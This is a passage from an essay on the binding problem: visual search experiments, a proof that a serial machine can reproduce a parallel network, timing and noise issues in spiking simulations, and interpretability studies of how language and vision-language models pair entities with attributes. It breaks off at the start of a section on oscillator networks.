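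Their main evidence was how long people take to find things. People find one red line among green ones about as quickly when there are thirty lines as when there are five. But if they must find a red vertical line among green vertical and red horizontal ones, every extra line adds to the time. Neither redness nor verticality alone identifies the target, so the searcher has to know which features go together.

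In their first experiment, which used coloured shapes in displays of up to 30 items, Treisman and Gelade found that the time for such searches rose linearly with the number of items, by about 60 milliseconds per item when the target was absent. When the target was present, the time per item was 0.43 times as long. Checking items one by one would produce a ratio of about a half, because a person must check every item to conclude that there is no target, but will on average find a target after checking about half of them. In other experiments the ratio stayed near a half even when changes to the display more than doubled the time per item.

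The pattern fits a serial search very well, but it also fits other explanations. Pashler (1987) objected that large displays encourage people to move their eyes, so the slope may partly measure eye movements. Treisman and Gelade had also tested few small displays. Their first experiment used displays of 1, 5, 15 and 30 items, and a single-item display may be a special case.

A parallel process with limited capacity can produce the same straight lines. Suppose the brain examines all the items at once but divides a fixed amount of processing among them. With twice as many items, each gets half as much, so the whole display takes twice as long. If items finish at different times and the capacity they release goes to the others, the target will on average finish about halfway through, which also gives the ratio of a half. *Information-Limited Parallel Processing in Difficult Heterogeneous Covert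 Visual Search* explains difficult searches with a parallel process of this general kind, limited by the information available about each item. It also cautions that some experiments on accuracy can show whether capacity is limited but not whether processing is serial.

Later experiments found no sharp division between fast and slow searches. People find some combinations, such as a particular shape that is also moving, almost as quickly in large displays as in small ones, which the original theory did not predict. In *A theoretical attempt to revive the serial/parallel-search dichotomy*, Liesefeld and Müller (2019) report that most visual search researchers have abandoned the distinction, because experiments contradicted the theory's core predictions and no reliable measure separated the two kinds of search.

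Many researchers have turned to versions of guided search, a theory in which simple features direct attention to the items most likely to be the target. Someone looking for a red vertical line can ignore everything green, so search time depends on the number of red items. Attention may still go to one item at a time. If it always goes to the target first, extra items don't add time and the search looks parallel, although the final step is serial.

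In one version of guided search, items pass through attention one by one, but the brain can then work on several at once. Researchers compare this to a car wash, where cars enter singly but a second can go in before the first has come out. Such overlap may explain why Treisman and Gelade's searchers spent only about 60 milliseconds on each item, when Roelfsema estimates that grouping the parts of an object takes 100 to 300 milliseconds. Alternatively, small coloured letters may need less grouping than whole animals. If the work on successive items does overlap, binding is neither strictly serial nor fully parallel.

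### What happens one object at a time

The brain's hardware and its initial response to a scene are both parallel. Neurons for familiar or simple combinations of features can bind them during that response. The evidence on arbitrary combinations is less clear, but according to both feature integration theory and Roelfsema's account, the brain binds them one object at a time. Of the proposed mechanisms, synchrony is the one that would let the brain bind several new objects at once, but it has the weakest experimental support. Pearce's statement that brains bind features simultaneously may therefore be true of the features within an object but not of all the objects in view.

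Even if the brain binds objects one at a time, it is very different from Turing's clerk, because each shift of attention involves huge numbers of neurons in many areas changing their activity together. In one curve-tracing study, the response to the target curve increased almost simultaneously in V1, another visual area and a frontal area that controls eye movements. "Serial" in this research means that the brain binds one object after another, whereas a serial machine might need billions of elementary operations to imitate a single shift of attention. But these accounts remove one reason to think that a computer would have to bind a whole scene in a single step, since the brain may not do so.

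They are less help with phenomenal binding. A person attending to the red square usually still seems to see the blue circle beside it. Perhaps the circle's colour and shape are only loosely joined until attention reaches them, and the person doesn't notice because looking at the circle is enough to join them. Or perhaps both shapes appear in one experience for a reason unrelated to attention. If Roelfsema is right, the neurons in Pearce's cat example fire faster and need not synchronise. Pearce could still ask how they amount to one perceived cat.

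## Whether a serial machine can reproduce a parallel process

When someone shifts attention to the red square, neurons in many parts of their brain change their activity together. A serial machine changes one number at a time, so the standard way to reproduce this is to keep all the old values until the machine has worked out all the new ones. If it replaced each value as it went, the last neuron would respond to a mixture of old and new activity.

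### Two tables

Suppose a network has many units that all change state together, in steps. A unit might be a detector that is on or off, or a model neuron with a voltage. Each unit's rule determines its next state from its present state and those of the units connected to it.

The serial machine keeps two tables, A and B, each with one row per unit. Table A starts with every unit's present state. The machine takes each unit in turn, works out its next state using only the old values in A, and writes the result in B. After the last unit, B contains the network's complete next state. The tables then swap roles, so in the next round the machine reads from B and writes over A.

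A proof by induction shows that this procedure reproduces the parallel network exactly. Let x(t) be the states of all the units at step t of the parallel run, and let f_i be the rule of unit i, so that x_i(t+1) = f_i(x(t)). The claim is that at the start of round t, the table the machine is about to read contains x(t). This is true of round 1 because the machine starts with the network's initial state. Suppose it is true of some round t. During that round the machine never writes in the table it is reading, so every rule receives x(t), regardless of the order in which the machine updates the units. The new entry for unit i is therefore f_i(x(t)) = x_i(t+1). At the end of the round the other table contains x(t+1), and after the swap the machine reads that table, so the claim is true of round t+1 and, by induction, of every round.

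The proof doesn't depend on what the units represent. If connections strengthen or weaken with use, as synapses do, their strengths are also states and get their own rows.

In each step the machine makes about one look-up per connection and one entry per unit, so the work per step is proportional to the number of units plus the number of connections. In *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) consider a network of 100,000 neurons with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion connections. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, looking up every connection at every step would take 10 trillion look-ups per simulated second. Simulators avoid most of these look-ups by processing a connection only when a spike passes along it. If each neuron fires once a second, the machine delivers a billion spikes and makes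 a billion neuron updates per simulated second.

Software for simulating spiking neurons uses a method much like the two tables. *Communication Sparsity in Distributed Spiking Neural Network Simulations to Improve Scalability* divides each step into a computation phase, which updates the neurons, and an exchange phase, which passes on their spikes. The program that Morrison and colleagues describe advances each neuron in turn and delivers no spikes until all the neurons have finished the step. In place of the second table, each neuron has a small store of incoming spikes, arranged by the step at which they are due. Every spike must take at least one step to arrive, because otherwise it would reach some neurons in the current step and others in the next, depending on the order in which the program processed them.

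### A network that binds by timing

Binding by synchrony looks like the hardest case for a serial machine, because only the simultaneous firing of neurons indicates which features belong together. The evidence that brains bind this way is weak, but synchrony is still a good test case.

Take four units for red, square, blue and circle. Red fires if blue fired on the step before, and blue fires if red did. Square and circle take turns in the same way. Two further units detect coincidences. The red-square detector fires if red and square both fired on the step before, and the red-circle detector fires if red and circle did. To represent a red square beside a blue circle, the machine starts with red and square at 1 and everything else at 0. The two-table method then gives these simulated spikes:

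| Simulated step | Red | Square | Blue | Circle | Red-square detector | Red-circle detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Red and square fire on odd steps, and blue and circle on even ones. The red-square detector responds and the red-circle detector stays silent, as they would if six separate devices ran in parallel. If the scene has a blue square and a red circle instead, red and circle start at 1. The red-circle detector then fires on steps 2 and 4, and the red-square detector never fires. All four features are active at some point in both runs, but the detectors distinguish the scenes.

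The machine never made two of these updates at once. Suppose it makes one update per microsecond, working along the row from left to right, so it computes step 2 in microseconds 1 to 6 and step 3 in microseconds 7 to 12. For step 3, it computes red's spike in microsecond 7, square's spike in microsecond 8 and blue's silence in microsecond 9. In wall-clock time, square's update was therefore as close to blue's as to red's. This makes no difference to the red-square detector, because the machine computes the detector's state at step 4, in microsecond 17, by looking up red and square in the table for step 3, where both have a 1.

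The network fails if the machine uses only one table. If the machine updates red first, it sets red to 0 because blue is 0, and then sets blue to 0 because red is now 0. The same happens to square and circle, so all four units stop firing. If it updates blue and circle first, all four units end up firing on every step, which is the ambiguous pattern 1111 that both detectors respond to. So a badly written serial program can produce a binding error by overwriting values that other units still need.

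The example doesn't explain how the network comes to group red with square, because the starting state already contained that information. Shadlen and Movshon raised the same objection to the synchrony theory. A fuller network would need more units to do the grouping, but the proof covers those units too, as long as they also follow rules.

### How much slower the serial machine is

The speed of a computation depends on how many operations it contains and on how many of them have to wait for others. Let T_1 be the total number of operations, which is also the time one processor takes if each operation takes one unit of time. Let T_∞ be the time with unlimited processors. This equals the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. With p processors, the shortest possible time T_p satisfies

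T_p ≤ T_1/p + T_∞

Blumofe and Leiserson (1999), in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, trace this bound to Ronald Graham and to Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*. Lecture notes from San José State University give a short proof, which assumes that the processors always do as much as they can. When at least p operations are ready, every processor is busy, and there can be at most T_1/p such steps before the work runs out. When fewer than p operations are ready, the processors do all of them, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one, so there can be at most T_∞ such steps.

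If each update counts as one operation, a network of 1,000 units that runs for 100 steps has a T_1 of 100,000 and a T_∞ of 100. A serial machine needs 100,000 units of time, ten processors need at most 10,000 + 100 = 10,100, and a fully parallel network needs 100. The serial machine is 1,000 times slower than the fully parallel network because it updates the 1,000 units one at a time.

Some computations gain much less from parallel hardware. A small example in Blumofe and Leiserson has 23 instructions, and its longest chain of instructions that must run one after another is 10, so even unlimited processors would make it only 2.3 times faster. Tracing a curve by letting activity spread along it also involves a long chain, because activity must reach each part of the curve before it can spread to the next.

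Brent ignored the time it takes to fetch data and to communicate between processors, so real machines can take longer than his bound. But these delays don't change the result of the computation.

### Missing a deadline

A serial machine can reproduce a parallel process too slowly to respond in time. Suppose a parallel network takes 200 milliseconds to work out which shape is red, and a robot has half a second to pick the red square off a moving belt. A serial machine that runs the network 1,000 times slower gets the right answer after 200 seconds, by which time the square has gone. If the belt is also simulated and slows down by the same factor, the simulated robot can still pick up the square.

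Input from the outside world creates a related problem. If the machine reads a camera image point by point while the scene is changing, it may combine the colour from one moment with the shape from another. It has to store a complete snapshot before processing the image, for the same reason that it needs two tables.

Engineers who build computers for brain models already trade speed against accuracy. SpiNNaker, a machine with many small processors, was designed to run model neurons in real time, typically updating them once per millisecond. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reports that a model that needs updates every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time can use the same hardware timing, but then runs ten times slower than real time. Even parallel processors can fall behind. According to *sPyNNaker*, a paper on the machine's software, a processor that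 receives unusually many spikes has to catch up when activity is lower.

Whether a machine meets its deadline depends on its speed and on how soon it has to respond. A fast enough serial machine would detect the red square in time, even where a parallel machine with slow enough parts would miss it.

### Continuous time and continuous voltages

The proof assumed that the network changes in steps and that its states fit in a table. Real neurons change continuously, and their voltages can take any value within a range, so the proof does not cover them. Turing left this gap when he admitted that, strictly speaking, no discrete-state machines exist.

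For some neuron models, a program can calculate in time steps without introducing any error between spikes. Suppose a neuron's voltage leaks away with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. In one millisecond it falls to e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of its starting value, whatever that value was. A program that multiplies the voltage by this number once per millisecond matches the continuous equation at each millisecond. Morrison and colleagues use a model with three changing quantities per neuron, and multiply them by a fixed matrix instead of a single number. More detailed neuron models often have no exact solution, so the program has to approximate, though smaller steps can reduce the error.

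Computers also round numbers, usually to about 16 significant digits. In single-neuron tests by Morrison and colleagues, rounding caused errors of around 10⁻¹⁴ millivolts in the voltage, compared with a firing threshold of 20 millivolts, and around 10⁻¹⁴ milliseconds in spike timing.

The gaps between digital values, if small enough, do not seem to make a computer less accurate than a brain. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, cites Hava Siegelmann's argument that even tiny gaps matter, because analogue systems, whose quantities vary continuously, could in theory compute things that no digital computer can. He also reports Sandberg and Bostrom's reply, which they call the argument from noise. Physical disturbances keep pushing an analogue device away from the value it should have, so a digital machine is no less accurate once the gaps between its values are smaller than those disturbances.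 This applies to brains because a neuron could use the hundredth decimal place of its voltage only if something kept that digit stable and something else could respond to it, and there is no evidence of either in a warm, noisy cell.

### Spikes forced onto a time grid

Rounding spike times is riskier than rounding voltages, at least if timing carries information. Many simulators move every spike to the next point on a regular time grid. With a step of one millisecond, spikes at 0.2 and 0.8 milliseconds both move to 1 millisecond and become simultaneous.

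Linssen, Babu and colleagues (2025) show in *NESTML* how moving spikes to points on a time grid can produce a spike that should not exist. Suppose, for illustration, that a coincidence detector fires at 10 millivolts, each incoming spike adds 6 millivolts, and the voltage decays with a time constant of 1 millisecond. If the spikes arrive 0.6 milliseconds apart, the first 6 millivolts have fallen to 3.3 when the second spike arrives, so the total is only 9.3 and the detector does not fire. If the program moves both spikes to the same grid point, the total is 12 and the detector fires. If one spike came from a red unit and the other from a circle unit, the simulation has wrongly joined red to the circle.

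How much this matters depends on the neural code. Binding by synchrony would tolerate differences of several milliseconds, so a 0.1-millisecond grid would rarely change a pairing directly. But small errors can add up across a network. Morrison and colleagues extended an experiment by Hansel and others in which 128 model neurons all excited one another. Forcing spikes onto the grid considerably distorted how strongly the neurons synchronised. Getting the synchrony right to within about 1% required timing a single neuron's spikes to within about 0.01 milliseconds. *EvtSNN*, a paper on another simulator, also reports that a 1-millisecond step changed the firing pattern, while a 0.01-millisecond step came close to the result with exact spike times.

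Halving the time step only halves the error. A better method is to estimate when the voltage crossed the threshold between two grid points and send the spike with that time attached. The receiving neuron then processes each incoming spike at its proper time within the step. With the most accurate estimate that Morrison and colleagues tried, halving the step cut the error about sixteenfold. In a network of 12,800 neurons, a version of this method also ran faster than the grid-based simulation whenever the timing error had to be below 0.023 milliseconds, because it could use larger steps for the same accuracy.

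Some simulators don't use the grid. *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons* (Krishnan, Porta Mana et al., 2018) describes event-driven programs, which keep a queue of spikes in order of simulated time. The program takes the next spike from the queue, updates the neurons that receive it, and predicts when they will fire. This processing is strictly serial, yet it avoids the false synchrony. However, maintaining the queue takes a lot of computation in large networks.

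A program that checks voltages only at certain moments can also miss a spike, if the voltage rises above the threshold and falls back between checks. Krishnan and colleagues found that this happened to fewer than one spike in 100 million under biologically realistic conditions. They also devised a test that catches every crossing in models with sufficiently simple equations. Time-grid errors come from the way programs record time, so a parallel computer that used the same grid would make them too.

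### Noise

When a spike arrives at a synapse, the synapse may or may not release neurotransmitter, depending on the random movements of small numbers of molecules. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) gives a release probability of about 50% for one type of connection in slices of brain tissue, and an estimate of about 10% for the same type in a living brain.

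The two-table method can handle randomness if each random outcome counts as an extra input to a unit's rule. Given the same outcomes, the serial and parallel runs are identical. If the serial machine draws its own outcomes with the same probabilities, individual runs will differ, but every possible course of events will be as likely as in the parallel process. In practice, computers use pseudo-random numbers, which come from a fixed procedure and eventually repeat, but the sequence can be too long for any simulation to reach the point where it repeats. If pseudo-random numbers ever proved inadequate, engineers could attach a physical source of randomness.

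Shores doubts that this is enough. He cites evidence that the brain's noise is 1/f noise, in which a disturbance can have effects long afterwards. He links this to Benoit Mandelbrot's "wild" randomness, where extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts. This is a good reason not to model the brain's noise as a series of independent coin tosses, but a program can instead generate random sequences with long-lasting effects and frequent extremes. Shores also cites research suggesting that analogue noise helps neural networks to learn. The benefit he describes comes from neurons trying out slightly different settings, and a digital machine can vary those settings in steps as small as its designers like.

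Noise can even reduce a simulation error. According to *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks*, aligning spikes to a grid creates artificial synchrony in a class of models without randomness, and adding noise removes it.

### Chaos, and how close a copy has to be

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two runs that began almost identically differ completely in their details. Rounding is enough to cause this. Computed from left to right with the usual 16-digit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because rounding loses the 1, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Morrison and colleagues warn that adding the same inputs in a different order can soon produce totally different spikes in a chaotic network. A serial machine will therefore match a parallel computer spike for spike only if it does the arithmetic in the same order. This is possible when the original is a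 computer program, but not when it is a brain, which has no such program to follow.

Nolte and colleagues measured how fast runs diverge in a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the runs had no detectable similarity. They then kept the random numbers the same and added one extra spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly, as did runs in which a minute current had shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

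No emulation could reproduce a particular brain's activity spike for spike under these conditions. But the model's own spikes also differed when it was restarted from the same state, and if the model is realistic, a brain's would too if someone could rewind it. It makes little sense to require a closer match from a copy, so the usual standard is that the copy should differ from the brain by no more than the brain's own variability. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which researchers measure by comparing a model's predictions with biological data. For chaotic networks, Morrison and colleagues recommend checking that the simulation reproduces the relevant large-scale measures, and suggest timing spikes about ten times more finely than the phenomenon of interest.

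The brain's own variability is hard to measure. When researchers show an animal the same picture many times, its attention and the input from the rest of its brain change between trials. Nolte and colleagues point out that nobody can yet separate these influences from noise within the circuit. A model might therefore meet a standard based on the total variation while leaving out something the brain was doing.

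Spike timing can be reliable even in a chaotic network. When Nolte and colleagues gave their model input like the cortex receives from the senses, some of its spikes became reliable to within milliseconds, despite the noise. *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* likewise notes that chaotic networks respond to changing signals less variably than one might expect. If binding depends on such spikes, an emulation has to reproduce them, and a coarse time grid might not be precise enough.

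A person who looks at the red square twice says both times that it is red, although the spikes almost certainly differ between the two occasions. Whatever binds the features must therefore tolerate that much random variation. It might not tolerate a systematic error such as false synchrony, because errors that are always in the same direction may not average out. Researchers can test for this by running the simulation again with exact spike times or smaller time steps and checking whether it still pairs the features correctly.

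Shores raises a different worry about divergence. He compares the brain to a slot machine, which nobody could copy faithfully without copying its unpredictability, and concludes that an emulated person might turn into someone else. That could matter a great deal to anyone hoping to survive as an emulation, but it matters much less for binding, because two people with different histories can both see that the square is red.

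Working one step at a time does not, in principle, prevent a machine from achieving functional binding. If a classical parallel network can work out that the square is red, or that Ann gave Ben the book, a serial machine with enough memory can do so by running that network more slowly. If the network is noisy or chaotic, the serial machine may not produce the same spikes, but it can pair the features correctly as often as the network does. Pearce does not deny this in principle. The argument does not extend to phenomenal binding, because a proof about which states follow which cannot show whether states calculated microseconds apart could belong to a single experience.

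## Binding in AI models that run on digital hardware

A serial machine can match features to objects if some ordinary parallel network can, so it matters whether such a network exists. Artificial neural networks are obvious candidates because they run as arithmetic on digital chips. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths, called weights, adds the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers are good enough, after which the weights normally stay fixed.

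In 2020, Greff and colleagues argued that neural networks were bad at binding. The networks needed far more data than people do and often failed when a task changed slightly. Some that had learned the video game Breakout, for example, could no longer play well when experimenters moved the paddle or added a wall. Greff and colleagues thought these problems arose because networks couldn't combine information from their different parts as the situation required. A network's design and weights largely determine where information goes, and neither changes after training. But to represent a red square, the network has to link red with square when the square appears and drop the link when it disappears.

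Greff and colleagues' complaint was about networks that learn. It doesn't apply to digital computers in general, since a few lines of ordinary code can store "red" in the square's record. They divided the problem into three parts. Segregation means dividing raw input into objects. Representation means keeping each object's features together and separate from those of other objects, so that a red square and a blue circle don't merge into the pattern 1111. Composition means using the separate objects to reach new conclusions, for example that the red one is left of the blue one. A network that separates the two shapes perfectly might still be unable to relate them. Greff and colleagues were convinced that a general mechanism for linking information as needed would solve the whole problem, and that networks could learn it without hand-written rules, but they were less sure what it would look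 like.

### How language models keep track of pairs

Much of the evidence since then comes from language models, which process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector in each layer. In every layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones, taking most from the tokens whose vectors match best. The model's weights stay fixed, but the matches depend on the text, so information can take a different route for each text. Attention was invented before the 2020 diagnosis, but researchers learned more recently how trained models use it to bind.

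In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts about people and places. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The researchers asked which city Bob lives in. The model can learn from its training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the text.

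They found that the model adds an index to each vector, and that a name and a country that belong together get the same index. In their notation, f is the part of the vector that represents the word itself. The index is b_E for names and b_A for countries, numbered from 0:

- Alice: f(Alice) + b_E(0)
- France: f(France) + b_A(0)
- Bob: f(Bob) + b_E(1)
- Thailand: f(Thailand) + b_A(1)

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country with Bob's index, which is 1, and finds Thailand. The index doesn't depend on the particular person or country, so if the second sentence were about Carol and Peru, they would get the same index.

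If this account is right, swapping the indices should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between b_A(1) and b_A(0) by comparing the vectors of second and first countries in 500 samples, so that differences between particular countries averaged out. They added this difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand. France then had index 1 and Thailand index 0, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In a model with about 30 billion weights, accuracy measured against the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the indices of the names instead had the same effect. When they swapped both, Alice and France shared an index again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

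The indices are also fairly general. In a test with three pairs to track, the researchers replaced the indices in the capitals task with ones from a task about coloured shapes. The model got 71% right, compared with 88% when they put back the task's own indices and about 30% with random vectors, which is no better than guessing. The larger models tested used indices more reliably than the smaller ones. When two indices are too similar, the model fails to distinguish them and starts to answer at random.

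An index of this kind serves the same purpose as spike timing in von der Malsburg's theory. It marks which object a feature belongs to without changing the feature. Any feature can have any index, so the model doesn't need a separate detector for every combination of name and country.

The indices seem to depend largely on order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a part of the model's activity that mainly encodes whether something came first, second or third in the text, and reports that changing it changes which attribute the model assigns to which entity. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that an index like this works less well in long lists. In their test, the model read that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and had to say what Tim loves. The researchers then replaced one of its internal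 vectors with the corresponding vector from another text, in which the second sentence was "Ann loves pie" and the question was about Ann. If the vector identified the answer by its position, the model should now answer "jam", because Joe's sentence is second. If it identified the answer by Ann's name, the model should answer "ale", and if it pointed directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

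The models used all three mechanisms: order, names and direct pointers. With 20 groups of items, order decided the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of one model's answers, and many of the others came from nearby places in the list, which suggests that the model's information about position was imprecise. Names and direct pointers made up for much of this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, and a formula combining the three mechanisms predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. Language models therefore do bind, but each of their methods has weaknesses, and they are least reliable in the middle of long lists.

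### Location as an index in pictures

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, cut a picture into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector, so an object that covers several patches is initially split across several vectors. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how one of these models, Qwen2-VL-7B, handles several objects at once. They gave it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them, and asked it to describe the remaining one.

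The model did this in two stages. Its middle layers computed the missing object's location, and its later layers used that location to retrieve the colour and shape. Location therefore serves as the index, much as order does in text. To test this, Assouel and colleagues asked the model for the colour of a particular shape in a grid of four, and swapped two objects' location signals in the later layers. In 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations, the model gave the other object's colour. The same swap had much less effect in earlier layers.

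The model made more mistakes when objects shared features. In one test it had to complete the description of a grid of 16 shapes. When the shapes came from nine colours and nine forms, it got 79% right. With only four colours and four forms, each object shared its colour with three others and its form with three others, and accuracy fell to 59%. The location signal was also weaker in these displays. When the researchers replaced it with the average signal from easier displays in which the missing object was in the same place, accuracy rose to 70%. In grids of nine shapes, the corresponding figures were 99%, 89% and 94%.

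Weak location signals therefore cause about half of the extra errors. The other half probably arises when the model retrieves the features, because the replacement signal already contained the right location. The patient R.M., who paired colours with the wrong letters, was also very poor at saying where things were. This similarity is at most suggestive, because the experiments covered only one model and nobody yet knows why shared features weaken its location signal.

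### Measuring how much a network encodes

A model that mispairs features may never have encoded the correct pairing, or it may have encoded it and failed to use it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, devised a way to measure how much is encoded. Let O be the list of which objects are present in a scene and which are absent, and let Z be the network's internal representation of the scene. They define binding information as

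I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, before Z is known, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a scene contains either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. H(O) is then 1 bit. The four simple detectors output 1111 in both cases, so H(O | Z) is also 1 bit and their output contains no binding information. Any representation that differs between the two scenes contains 1 bit of binding information.

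A representation can also reduce the uncertainty by encoding which features are present, because a scene with no red cannot contain a red square. To exclude this contribution, Huang and colleagues subtract the information about features, I(F; Z), where F is the list of features present. In the example, both scenes have the same features, so this term is zero.

They applied the measure to DINOv2-Large, a network that processes images. Each picture contained 18 non-overlapping shapes, drawn from eight colours and eight forms. H(O) was 39.9 bits. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, they trained small networks, called probes, to identify the objects present from DINOv2's vectors. DINOv2 condenses each picture into one summary vector, and the best probe recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5%, from it. DINOv2 also has a vector for each patch of the picture, and a probe recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2%,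 from the full set. These are minimum figures, because a better probe might recover more.

The simplest probes, which only add signals, recovered 5.7 bits from the summary vector, nearly all of it about which features were present. Evidence for red plus evidence for square gives the same sum whether or not the square is red, which is the same problem as with the four detectors. Probes that could also multiply signals recovered 17.9 bits.

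The full set of patches probably does so well because it preserves location, and when objects don't overlap, a shared location is enough to pair a colour with a shape. In artificial scenes of solid objects, lowering the camera so that objects hid more of each other reduced the share of binding information from 58.7% to 45.0%. That test used a more condensed representation than the full set of patches and excluded what the features alone could explain.

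A probe can find information that the network never uses. Huang and colleagues reproduce an example in which a vision-language model, asked to describe one cell of a grid of patterns, combined parts of two neighbouring cells and reported "a triangle with an X inside". The model made far fewer errors of this kind when researchers gave it each cell as a separate picture. The shapes were the same, so the model could evidently recognise them but had trouble keeping them apart.

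### Taking objects one at a time

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to interference. They compared the vectors that another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, produces for single objects. A red L and a red T had partly similar vectors, as did a red L and a green L. This fits a code that represents colour and shape separately (a correlation of 0.93) better than one with a distinct pattern for each combination (0.63). Separate codes need fewer patterns and let a model represent combinations it has never met, but they also make a search for a green T partly match every green L and every red T. In a crowded display, the model gave more attention to these objects than to ones that shared neither feature with the target.

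The remedy Haputhanthri and colleagues studied is to make the model describe the objects one at a time before it answers. For each object, it writes out the coordinates, then the shape and colour. To see whether this changes anything inside a model, they examined Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point in this way. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention focused on the object at that place, although the training had not required this. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one in the list, the model jumped ahead and continued from there. It also kept track of which objects it had already counted.

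They then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B either to point before answering or to answer directly. In the search task, the model had to determine whether a display of 50 objects contained a particular combination, such as a blue H. Both versions became almost perfect when there was exactly one target. Only the version that pointed still did well with several targets, which should make the task easier. In the counting task, the models were trained on up to 10 objects and tested on 11 to 15. The version that pointed still did well on the larger numbers, while the accuracy of direct answers fell to 0%.

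The model could have scored 0% simply because it had never given an answer above 10 in training. Counting also depends more on separating objects than on pairing their features, so the search task is better evidence about binding. A comparison of written formats also helps. The model did best when it wrote the coordinates just before each description, and worse when dots replaced the coordinates or the description came first, so the benefit did not come simply from writing a longer answer.

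The researchers' conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors is too strong as a general claim. Both versions had trouble counting objects in photographs of real scenes, even for the numbers of objects they had trained on. The method also required written examples for each task, which would be impractical for a general-purpose model.

Still, the result is relevant to the question about serial machines. The network made binding mistakes when it examined the whole picture in parallel, because similar objects interfered with each other. It made fewer when part of the process was more serial and it attended to one object after another, which is how Treisman and Roelfsema think people bind new combinations.

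### Which errors remain

People often treat any mistake about a crowded picture as a binding error, but some mistakes have other causes. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, wrote 2,860 multiple-choice questions about photographs and sorted them into four types. Each had one right answer and two wrong ones, so guessing would give 33.3%. The wrong answers were deliberately close. In a question about an object's colour, for example, one of them was the colour of something else in the picture. As a control, he asked the same questions with a plain grey image in place of the photograph. The results for one model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, show why this was necessary:

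| Type of question | Example | With the photograph | With a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | What colour is the handle? | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| Part and whole | How are the man and the pants related? | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Spatial relation | Where is the person relative to the car? | 42.6% | 33.8% |
| Counting | How many cars are there? | 38.1% | 24.5% |

The part-and-whole questions were useless as a test of vision because people can answer them without a picture. Anyone would guess, for example, that the man is wearing the pants rather than the reverse. On 500 further questions of this type, six models scored between 66% and 95% with the grey image. The photograph made a large difference on the attribute questions, which are the closest to feature binding. The model was much weaker on spatial relations and counting, although this comparison is not quite fair because the question types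 mostly used photographs from different collections.

Three more recent models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B, scored 55% to 59% overall, with 40% to 51% on spatial relations and 39% to 45% on counting. All of these are downloadable models much smaller than the strongest commercial systems, so their scores are a poor guide to the best that digital hardware can do. The scores do show that a model can describe pictures fluently and still be unreliable at identifying which object is where.

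Further training improved some results much more than others. After Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on his questions, its accuracy on spatial questions from a separate test rose from 62.8% to 85.9%. Training on spatial questions alone raised it to 87.1%, while training on the other types alone raised it to only 66.1%. Two other models gained much less. Training on spatial questions improved counting accuracy by about 4 percentage points in two of the models and not at all in the third. Greff and colleagues hoped for one general binding mechanism. If these models have one, training it on one type of question does little to improve their performance on the others.

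### Networks that bind by simulated rhythm

Some researchers have built synchrony into artificial networks deliberately, in spite of the poor evidence that brains bind this way. The usual starting point is the Kuramoto model, a set of equations for how oscillators, such as flashing fireflies, fall into step. Each oscillator i has a phase θ_i, its position in its cycle, which changes at the rate

ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

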